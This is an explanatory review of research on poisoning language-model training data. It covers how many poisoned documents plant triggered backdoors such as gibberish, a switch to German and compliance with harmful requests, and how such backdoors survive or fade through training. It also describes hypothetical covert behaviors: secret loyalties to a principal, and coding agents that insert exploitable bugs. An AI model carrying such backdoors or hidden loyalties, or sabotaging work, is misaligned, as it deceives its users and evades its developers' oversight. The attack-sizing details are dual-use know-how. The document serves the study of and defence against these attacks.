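# Which behaviors pretraining poisoning can install, from gibberish output to covert goals

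## How text in a training corpus can plant a behavior

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in a language model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, get most of their knowledge from trillions of words that developers copy from the public web, and nobody reads all of it first. Anyone who can edit a Wikipedia article or publish a code repository can therefore write a small part of what a future model learns from. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, this has already happened outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails.

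In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 documents teach a model to produce gibberish on cue, whatever the size of the corpus. This is the best-known result on how much text an attacker needs. The fixed-count result combines two claims: constancy, that the number of documents needed does not grow with the corpus, and smallness, that this number is only a few hundred. Constancy can be true without smallness. For example, a more complicated behavior might take 50,000 documents in one corpus and the same number in a corpus ten times larger.

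### What each stage of training changes

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the developer runs the model over one batch of text after another and shifts the weights a little each time, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the training maximizes a sum that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives in essentially this form:

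$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model learns grammar, facts, code and writing styles because they all help it predict the next token. The training objective is the same whether the text is true or false and whether its author is honest or dishonest. Pretraining poisoning needs only this ordinary learning process. If a certain phrase often precedes a certain reply in the corpus, training adjusts the weights so that the model gives that reply a higher probability after that phrase.

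Mid-training continues with the same rule on a smaller and more selective body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data are public at every stage. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and general questions, with some instructions and worked reasoning mixed in. A further 50 to 100 billion tokens accustomed them to long documents. Proportions vary considerably between developers, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 1.9 trillion tokens for mid-training alone. Developers typically also lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each shift in the weights, to almost zero over this stage. According to *ReMiT* (2026), this can consolidate behaviors the model has already acquired. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*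 (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose models went straight from pretraining to post-training, leaves open whether it also consolidates behaviors installed by poisoning.

These stages produce a program that continues text. It may answer a question with five more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as a command line. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. It still learns to predict the next token, but only its predictions of the response tokens count. This mainly teaches form, such as whose turn it is and what a tool call looks like. In preference training, the developer supplies two responses to a prompt and marks the better one, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the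 other. Much of a chatbot's tone and many of its refusals come from this step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them (for mathematics or code, the grader can be a program that checks the result), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

All of this is small next to pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, under 1% of the pretraining total. Stages can also repeat. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a second fine-tuning on the best outputs of that reinforcement learning, and then reinforcement learning again.

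Clean post-training can leave a planted behavior in place because reinforcement learning acts only on what the model does during training. If no training prompt contains the attacker's phrase, the model rarely produces the planted reply, so graders rarely penalize it.

Someone who can only post on the web can mainly influence pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne point out that such an attacker cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or ends up in the final dataset. An insider can read those filters and write poison that passes them, and can also add examples to private post-training datasets.

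### Triggers, payloads and backdoors

Suppose a prankster wants a chatbot to end its reply with a remark about otters whenever a user mentions a teal umbrella. The prankster publishes several hundred web pages that mention both. Each page is a poisoned document. The mention of the umbrella is the trigger, the feature of the input that switches the behavior on, and the otter remark is the payload, the behavior itself. If the chatbot answers normally unless a user mentions a teal umbrella, the prankster has planted a backdoor.

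The pages could take either of two forms. Demonstration documents show the behavior through imitation conversations in which a user mentions the umbrella and an assistant responds with the otters. Declaration documents state the behavior as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a line in a mock manual about how assistants respond to umbrellas. Hu and colleagues introduced declaration documents to pretraining poisoning. They reason that clean conversations in post-training can easily overwrite a pattern of response but may not correct a belief about what a situation calls for.

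An attacker can also plant a behavior that needs no trigger, for example by filling pages with assertions that otters are the most intelligent of all animals. Any user who asks about animal intelligence might then get the otter answer. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested one such untriggered behavior, which they called belief manipulation, alongside three backdoors. An untriggered behavior can reach more users, and the attacker doesn't have to get a trigger in front of the model, but the behavior is also easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne rate broad political bias as the least worrying kind of subversion because an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics, without having to guess a secret phrase.

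### Documents, tokens and shares

Researchers measure poison by the number of poisoned documents (the poison count), the number of poisoned tokens, or the share of all training tokens that are poisoned (the poisoning rate). If $n$ poisoned documents average $L$ tokens each and the corpus has $T$ tokens in total, the poisoning rate is $nL/T$.

Zhang and colleagues mostly used a poisoning rate of 0.1% in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million poisoned tokens. The number of poisoned documents depends on their length. At 1,680 tokens each, the average in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, there would be about 60,000. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% of a corpus of the same size with 2,500 documents, which implies 200 tokens each. At that length, 100 million tokens would fill 500,000 documents. Two attacks at the same rate can therefore differ more than eightfold in the number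 of poisoned documents.

A poisoning rate also means little unless the corpus is specified, because the same amount of poisoned text is a smaller share of a larger corpus. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text of their smallest model and 0.00016% of the training text of their largest. The rate drops twentyfold even though the attacker does the same work. The rate also depends on the training stage, since 100 million tokens would be 0.1% of Olmo 3's mid-training text but less than 0.002% of its pretraining text.

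### Two scales of breadth

A planted remark about otters is very different from the behavior a spy or a dishonest executive would want to plant. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 research agenda for the machine learning field by Joe Kwon and colleagues, proposes two scales for measuring such differences. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal.

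Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the agenda, gives the end points of two scales, activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of conditions that switch the behavior on. It runs from a trigger the attacker chose in advance, such as one exact string, to the model assessing every situation for itself. Action breadth runs from a single act specified beforehand to whatever the model judges useful in the circumstances.

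| Planted behavior | What switches it on | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | One exact string | Produces nonsense, always the same kind of output |
| Biased advice | Any question on a chosen topic | Favors one chosen answer, in varying words |
| Subtle sabotage | Signs of a certain kind of user or project | Adds a flaw that fits the work at hand |
| Persistent loyalty | The model's own reading of the situation | Whatever it judges useful to the principal |

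A behavior can be broad on one scale and narrow on the other. Biased advice needs no trigger, so its activation is broad, but its action is nearly as narrow as gibberish because the attacker chooses in advance which printer or river the model will favor. Sabotage is broader in action. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that recognizes American software projects by their conventions and inserts a different exploitable bug in each. The attacker chooses the type of harm but leaves the details to the model. A password that switches on full loyalty would combine the narrowest activation with the broadest action.

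A trigger can also fall between an exact string and a judgment. Hu and colleagues used one trigger that consisted of any file path containing a certain company's name, and it worked as well on paths absent from the poison as on those in it. The model had learned a pattern, though still one that a simple text search could find. An earlier scheme has only two categories for such cases. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call a trigger or a behavior "concrete" if it is a fixed operation on the text, such as inserting a word, and "meta" if the text has to satisfy some concept, such as containing an insult. Under that scheme, a reply containing an insult and a campaign on behalf of a foreign government would both count as meta, even though most of the range that matters to an attacker with real goals lies between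 them.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that installing a behavior farther along the scales probably requires more poisoned documents. For a backdoor, the attacker specifies a behavior and the model has to learn one association. For a loyalty, the attacker specifies a goal, so the model has to represent who the principal is and what they want, recognize opportunities to act, and weigh the risk of detection. Banerjee and Aarne think the difference depends more on the model than on the attack. In their view, the same poisoning method that gives today's models a simple bias could give a more capable model a scheming loyalty, although they doubt that an outsider's text in pretraining is precise enough to do this. A capable model already knows who the world's governments and executives are and roughly what they want, so poison would not have to teach that, but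 this knowledge doesn't give the model a disposition to act on it covertly. Neither argument is based on a count of documents.

### Three tests of an installed behavior

A study may show that a model learned the planted behavior, that the behavior stays off when it should, or that it survives post-training. An attacker wants all three, and success on one is weak evidence for the others.

The usual measure of whether a model has learned a behavior is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the behavior appears. Studies differ in what they count as an appearance. Zhang and colleagues used a second model to measure how improbable each reply was, and counted replies above a set threshold as gibberish. Hu and colleagues ran their agent 32 times on each prompt and recorded a success if any attempt contained the harmful command. That is a fair measure for an attacker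 who needs to succeed only once, but it gives far higher rates than scoring single attempts. If attempts are independent, a behavior that appears in 2% of them will appear at least once in 32 attempts about 48% of the time. Researchers should also run the same test on an unpoisoned model, because some of what looks like a planted belief or preference may be an ordinary error. Hu and colleagues ran this control, and their clean models never produced the command.

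A behavior's selectivity is how reliably it stays off when it should. Souly and colleagues checked it on inputs with no trigger and, as a harder test, on inputs with a false trigger that looked similar to the real one. A model with a planted loyalty can misfire by acting when the condition for acting is absent or by acting for the wrong politician, and Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured the two separately in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. A version they trained without counterexamples acted somewhat more often when it should have, but it also acted in about a fifth of the conversations where it should not have, which a high success rate alone would have hidden. For untriggered behaviors, the comparable question is whether the bias stays on its topic or spreads to neighboring ones.

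Survival is the loosest of the three terms. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training compared with unpoisoned models, which is a low bar. Hu and colleagues use the term persistence both for a backdoor that succeeded on 92.7% of prompts at the end of post-training and for one that succeeded on 1.4%. Souly and colleagues did not test survival in the main experiments behind the fixed-count result. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning first.

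A behavior can also become stronger from one stage to the next. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, attack success was low right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of user messages, and rose after fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format.

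## Gibberish, language switching and fixed replies

Before 2025, experiments on pretraining poisoning typically assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus. Under that assumption, large models look fairly safe because their corpora are so big. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a corpus of 260 billion, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, repeated Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack but kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as they increased the size of the corpus.

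### Seventy-two models

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. Practitioners call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal and regard it as the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each corpus. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

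Model size and corpus size rise together in this design, so a larger corpus might dilute the poison while a larger model cancels that effect by learning more from each document. The researchers therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three poison counts and three repeats from different random starting points, this makes $(4 + 2 \times 2) \times 3 \times 3 = 72$ models.

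To tell gibberish from normal output they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Pretraining maximizes this same sum. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and very high for random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts that were not in its training data, once with the trigger appended and once without, and took the difference in average perplexity. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because an increase that large means the text is noticeably degraded. Because the measure is an average, it can't be used to tell what share of prompts the trigger works on.

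No model learned the behavior reliably from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250, and the increase in perplexity at the end of training was above 200, four times the threshold. In the success curves Anthropic published with its account of the study, the four curves for 500 documents rise almost together, mostly between a quarter and a little over half of the way through training, and end at perplexity increases of roughly 355 to 460.

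With 250 documents, the models' results match less closely. The 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, and the two larger models soon after. The 600-million-parameter model started only at about 75% and finished at about 240, roughly half the level of the others. This smallest model had by far the highest poisoning rate, so it should have been the easiest to poison if dilution were what mattered.

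The runs with half and double the usual text are the cleanest evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, because only the amount of training text changes. The smallest model's perplexity began to climb after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, between 150 and 250, whether it was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. These runs cover only a fourfold range of training text. The headline result covers a much wider range, from 12 to 260 billion tokens, but model size also increased across those runs.

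The number 250 is the middle one of three values that the researchers tried, so it is only a rough guide to the minimum, which for this setup lies somewhere above 100. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the attack's effect began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the failed runs with 100 may have stopped just short of the number needed.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, an average of about one document per billion tokens. Current corpora are much larger than any in the study. Olmo 3's pretraining text is about 23 times the size of the study's largest corpus, so extending the result to Olmo 3 means extrapolating by about the same factor as the standard runs covered. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend holds as models grow.

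### Behaviors that show before post-training

A pretrained model that has not yet gone through post-training will continue a harmful request with harmful text, because such text tends to follow such requests. Researchers therefore can't detect a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests at this stage, since the clean model does the same thing. They would have to finish pretraining, teach the model to refuse, and then check whether the trigger undoes the refusal. Souly and colleagues write that complying with harmful requests would have been the ideal behavior for their second set of experiments, but that they passed it over for this reason. Anthropic gives vulnerable code as another example of a behavior that researchers can measure reliably only after fine-tuning for the task.

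Researchers needed a behavior that would be abnormal even for a model fresh from pretraining. Gibberish qualifies, but it is an easy behavior to install because any nonsense counts as success. Souly and colleagues describe it as a collapse of the model's output distribution.

The second behavior they chose is a switch from English to German, which requires the model to keep producing coherent text while changing its language. Scoring is easy and objective, and a model doesn't score better just because it is more capable, as it might if graders were rating how harmful an answer is. Requiring a behavior to show up before post-training still excludes most of what an attacker with real goals would want, because those behaviors appear only in a model that already converses, writes code on request or uses tools.

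### The switch to German

Training dozens more models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers used Pythia, an open model family whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from many points in training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version about halfway through pretraining, at batch 71,000 of 143,000, and resumed training on a mixture of clean text and passages that switch to German after the trigger. They defined the attack success rate as the share of triggered continuations that switched language.

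The experiments varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how often poisoned batches appeared. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. At a lower rate, the model had to train on more clean text to reach the same number of poisoned examples, but the extra clean text made little difference.

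The more densely the poisoned examples were packed into batches, the more of them the model needed. Each batch had 1,024 examples, and the model's weights changed once per batch. If half of the examples were poisoned, 512 of them went into a single update, whereas at 10% about the same number was spread over five updates. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this directly. The effect appeared only when a batch held many poisoned examples, which they don't expect in a realistic attack.

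A related experiment started from three checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and trained each one at the same learning rate on batches made entirely of poisoned examples. All three reached a high success rate after four batches. The last checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean text as the first but was no more resistant. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as clean data grows for a second behavior too. But four batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, so the result is not evidence that a few hundred would be enough.

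Once the success rate was near 100%, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more batches. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poison. One model lost the behavior faster than another at first but showed more of it after 3,000 batches. With only three arrangements to compare, the researchers drew no general rule. The clean training was also short, since 1,700 batches are little more than 1% of Pythia's pretraining.

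In a separate run, poisoned with five full batches near the end of pretraining, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of further training, so each additional drop of the same size takes several times as much clean text as the one before. Right after poisoning, the model also sometimes switched to German on a false trigger that resembled the real one, but clean training quickly corrected this. Early poison may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker and harder to trigger by accident.

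The researchers ran only a small, simulated test of whether the backdoor survives post-training. They wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English, and fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on them. The backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero, whether or not they first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions. They repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, after using fine-tuning to install the same backdoor. About 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

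These examples train directly against the planted behavior, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to write them. The test therefore probably overstates how much of the backdoor ordinary post-training would remove. Hu and colleagues cite the study as showing that such backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training, but the study doesn't show this. Souly and colleagues list survival through realistic post-training as an open question, and say in their ethics statement that they did not demonstrate a working end-to-end attack.

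### Compliance with harmful requests

Fine-tuning experiments avoid the measurement problem because the model can already refuse. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests containing the trigger followed by compliance. When they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples hardly changed.

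The researchers always included as many refusals as poisoned examples. This probably helped the backdoor stay selective, because the model saw a balanced mix of requests with and without the trigger. An attacker who can only add poison would have to rely on whatever refusals the developer includes.

They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, although that model needed more poisoned examples. They also used the service to plant the German switch. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. An automated search for a simple formula that fits these results produced

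$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. Solving for the $\beta$ that gives a success rate $s$ yields

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/s)}\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)}.$$

Dataset size appears inside a double logarithm, so it has very little influence. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about a sixth. In fine-tuning, the number is therefore constant for practical purposes, though not strictly. For the Pythia experiments, the search produced a formula that does not include the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas fit equally well within the range they tested, so the double logarithm is not a reliable basis for extrapolating beyond it.

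The learning rate and the order of the training data, neither of which an outsider controls, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. When they put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor, and almost nothing was left of it after 100,000 of them. Poisoned examples at the very end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate was constant, but they failed when the learning rate declined toward zero over the run, as it commonly does in practice.

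### A reply that is missing from the corpus

In all of these attacks the poisoned text shows the behavior openly, so a developer who knew the payload could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, however, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a fixed reply to a secret prompt without putting either one in the training text. They intended this as a way to protect datasets. A publisher could plant such a secret in a dataset before releasing it, then check whether someone else's model had trained on the dataset by testing whether it gives the reply to the secret prompt.

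The secret consists of a prompt of 256 random tokens and a reply of 1, 5 or 10 more. Training on any text pushes a model's weights in a particular direction. The researchers used a clean model of their own to compute the direction in which training on the secret would push the weights, then had a program search for other passages that together push them the same way. Training on those passages makes a new model more likely to give the reply to the prompt, even though it never trained on the secret itself. The secret is not completely hidden, because pieces of the reply two or three tokens long appear in the sample of poison that Bouaziz and colleagues print.

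They pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens. For each secret they made 64 passages of 256 tokens and repeated them until poison made up about 0.003% of the corpus. They then checked whether each token of the reply was among the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point. An unpoisoned model would pass this check by chance for about 0.04% of tokens. With replies of five tokens, the smallest model passed for 20% of the tokens, the middle one for 80% and the largest for all of them.

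This is a much looser standard than an attack success rate, because a token ranked fifteenth can pass even though the model would rarely write it. It is enough for detection, since the probability of doing as well by chance was about $10^{-55}$ for four secrets in the largest model. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could get the model to produce the reply, and including the secret word for word in the corpus was a more effective way to teach it.

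Bouaziz and colleagues then trained the models on another billion tokens of clean text, and the three accuracies stayed the same. They call this step fine-tuning, but the text came from the same corpus as the pretraining data, so it resembles extra pretraining more than the training on conversations and preference comparisons that turns a model into a chatbot. They leave post-training to future work. They also did not try to disguise the poison, which is a jumble of words, and an off-the-shelf quality filter rated every passage as low quality.

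One of their side experiments bears on the fixed-count result. They kept the amount of poison the same while increasing the 360-million-parameter model's corpus from 5 to 10 and then 20 billion tokens. The poisoning rate fell to a quarter, but the share of reply tokens in the top 20 only went from 25% to 25% to 20%. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that a model needs a critical mass of poison, here around 120,000 tokens, and that the ratio matters less. That is fewer than 500 passages of 256 tokens each. The evidence is thin because the experiment used a single secret, and results seem to vary a lot between secrets. A model of the same size with the same poisoning rate scored 80% in the test above. Still, the experiment suggests that the amount of poison needed also stays roughly constant in an attack that works quite differently from the gibberish one.

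### Constancy and smallness

Souly and colleagues showed that the smallest number of poisoned documents that reliably plants gibberish lies between 100 and 250 for corpora from 6 to 260 billion tokens. This is evidence that the number needed is both small and constant across corpus sizes, but only for gibberish. Most of their other experiments vary the amount of clean data, so they provide evidence that the number is also constant for other behaviors, but they don't establish that a few hundred documents would be enough.

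The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can vary with dataset size, at least in fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack in which a model picks up a sentiment about some person or thing by training on a teacher model's answers. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, which is very unlike a web corpus.

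*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) is closer to the experiments of Souly and colleagues, because the planted behavior is again a reply in German. When fine-tuned on 100,000 clean examples in batches of 128, Qwen3-8B learned the behavior from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. This minimum appears to depend on the batch size. Adding more clean data to the 500 weakened the behavior as the average number of poisoned examples per batch fell below one. If the same limit applied to pretraining, the gibberish attack should have weakened steadily as the corpus grew. But the attack still worked in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the poisoned documents were a billion tokens apart and almost every batch contained none.

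Constancy also applies only to the planted behavior, not to the general damage that poison does to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's perplexity on clean text rose roughly in proportion to a power of the poisoning rate. They compared models trained on equal amounts of text, where the number and the share of poisoned tokens go up together, so their results can't show which of the two caused the rise. They also used much higher rates than an attacker would, because a backdoor can form at rates too low to harm the model's general performance.

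The claim that the number is small is the weaker of the two. For a single behavior, the number of documents needed changed more than fourfold with the learning rate. It may vary much more between behaviors, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. Anthropic notes that earlier work found backdoors in code and bypassing safety training harder to achieve than gibberish. When Hu and colleagues planted a harmful agent command with 2,500 documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. The two results are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training and Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before it, but they give no reason to assume that 250 is typical.

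The number also refers to documents that reach the final corpus, not documents posted on the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a poisoned comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of getting through collection and filtering. At that rate, an outsider who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus has to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. If a behavior took 25,000 documents, the outsider would have to post on about 19 million pages, while an insider who can write directly to the training data would need to add only the 25,000 documents.

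## Why the number of documents can matter more than their share

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned learned the backdoor even though about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next. The likely reason is that almost none of the clean text had anything to do with the trigger, so training on it changed the model's weights without erasing what each poisoned document had taught.

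### What clean text teaches about a rare trigger

Consider a much simpler predictor than a neural network, one that only keeps a tally of what followed each phrase. Suppose a trigger appears in $n$ poisoned documents, always followed by gibberish, and in $m$ clean documents, always followed by ordinary text. The predictor's estimate is then

$$P(\text{gibberish} \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

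In this formula, the estimate depends on the poison's share of the documents that contain the trigger, not on the size of the corpus. If the attacker invents a string that nobody else uses, $m$ is zero and the estimate is 1, whether the corpus holds a thousand other documents or a billion.

A neural network needs multiple poisoned documents to learn the behavior. Each one shifts the weights a little toward gibberish after the trigger, and the behavior appears once enough of these shifts have added up. A clean document without the trigger doesn't directly counteract these shifts, because the model's error on that document doesn't depend on what the model would write after the trigger. The number of poisoned documents needed then depends on how far each one moves the model and how far the model has to move, but not on how much clean text lies in between.

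The argument has a weak step, because a network stores everything in the same weights. Training on clean text, such as recipes and court rulings, changes weights that the backdoor also uses, so it can weaken the backdoor even when the text doesn't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues observed this weakening, which was slow in pretraining and almost complete in fine-tuning. Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to plant later. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the start of Llama's fine-tuning but not at the end, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. If clean text weakened backdoors quickly, a backdoor would settle at a strength that depended on how often poisoned documents appeared, so their share would matter. The argument therefore supports a constant required number of documents only while poisoned documents strengthen the backdoor faster than the text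 between them weakens it.

Statistical theory supports the point about rarity. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved that a backdoor's success depends jointly on the poisoning rate, the trigger and the distribution of the clean data. Among triggers of the same size, the most effective one moves inputs in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can work. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) similarly concludes that, for an ideal classifier, poisoned examples dominate most easily where clean ones are sparse.

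The tally also implies that clean data that does contain the trigger should weaken a backdoor. A fine-tuning experiment in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) fits this prediction. The trigger was an instruction paired with responses that showed an unwanted trait. The researchers replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of those responses with clean ones but kept the instruction. In every setup, the trait became weaker when the instruction was present. But each replacement also removed a poisoned response, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding clean ones.

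### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data without the trigger can even help the attacker, as it did in *Homeopathic Learning*. The paper's first experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has no visible connection to the trait. This requires both models to have started from the same base model.

The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered 72.0% of the test prompts containing the name in German, and none of the prompts without it. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned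 lists for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the longer training does not explain the difference. Adding ordinary data also strengthened the poisoned behavior in other experiments that did not involve subliminal learning.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous, because the name and the number task always occur together and the model could associate German with either. Fine-tuning favors small changes to the model, and associating German with the task takes a smaller change because the task makes up much more of the input than the name does. This association doesn't show in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean examples contain the task without the German trait, which makes the name the better explanation for the trait.

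A small regression model expresses this in a formula. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The share of the trait that shows up in conversations containing the name is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, and $c$ is much larger. $q$ ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. With the constants the researchers chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data are unrelated, $L$ stays at about 3%. In the experiment, too, the model gave no German replies when general instructions replaced the clean number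 lists.

As matching clean data become plentiful, the formula's $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share. Half of the trait then comes through when $n_p$ equals $c$, however large the dataset grows. But $c$ could be 15 or 15 million, so the formula gives no reason to expect that a small number of poisoned examples is enough.

A web corpus might supply the necessary contrast for many backdoors, since it contains nearly every kind of text without the trigger. But the researchers did not test pretraining. Apart from a small image classifier, they used two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly always trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights of the smaller model on the number lists, it learned the backdoor but in most runs lost it later in training. The regression model also omits batch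 effects, so it doesn't reproduce the weakening they saw when poisoned examples became rarer than one per batch.

### Behaviors that clean text contradicts

Clean data can counteract an untriggered behavior because the behavior doesn't depend on a rare string. For example, an attacker might want the model to claim that otters are the most intelligent animals. The clean corpus already discusses animal intelligence, mostly in favor of apes, dolphins and crows. Those passages train the model to give other answers, and a larger corpus contains more of them.

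In the tally, $m$ is no longer zero but grows with the corpus. If clean text answers the question $f$ times per token and the corpus has $T$ tokens, then $m = fT$. To reach a probability $s$ for the false answer, the attacker needs

$$n = \frac{s}{1-s}\,fT$$

poisoned documents, a number that rises in proportion to the corpus. Say the question comes up once in every 10 million tokens. An attacker who wants the otter answer half the time would need 1,200 documents in a corpus of 12 billion tokens, 26,000 in one of 260 billion, and 590,000 in one the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text. For a behavior like this, the poisoning rate would be the right measure and constancy would fail.

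This argument uses an invented frequency rather than a measured one, and a language model does more than count how often a claim appears. It might give more weight to a claim that comes with detail, or learn that certain kinds of pages are unreliable. The subject also matters. Hardly anyone has written about the founding of an obscure village, so few documents would contradict a false claim about it, and the claim might behave much like a rare trigger.

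Halder and colleagues found the same contrast in a regression problem where each training example carries information about only one of many separate quantities. When each quantity has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can outweigh them, and the added error is proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate and $\tau$ limits how much any one example can count. When every quantity has many clean examples, they dilute the poison, and the added error is proportional to $(\varepsilon\tau)^2$. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% and the same $\tau$, the second expression is a thousand times smaller. The theory describes general loss of accuracy in a simplified problem, so it supports the reasoning about dilution but doesn't show how language models acquire false beliefs.

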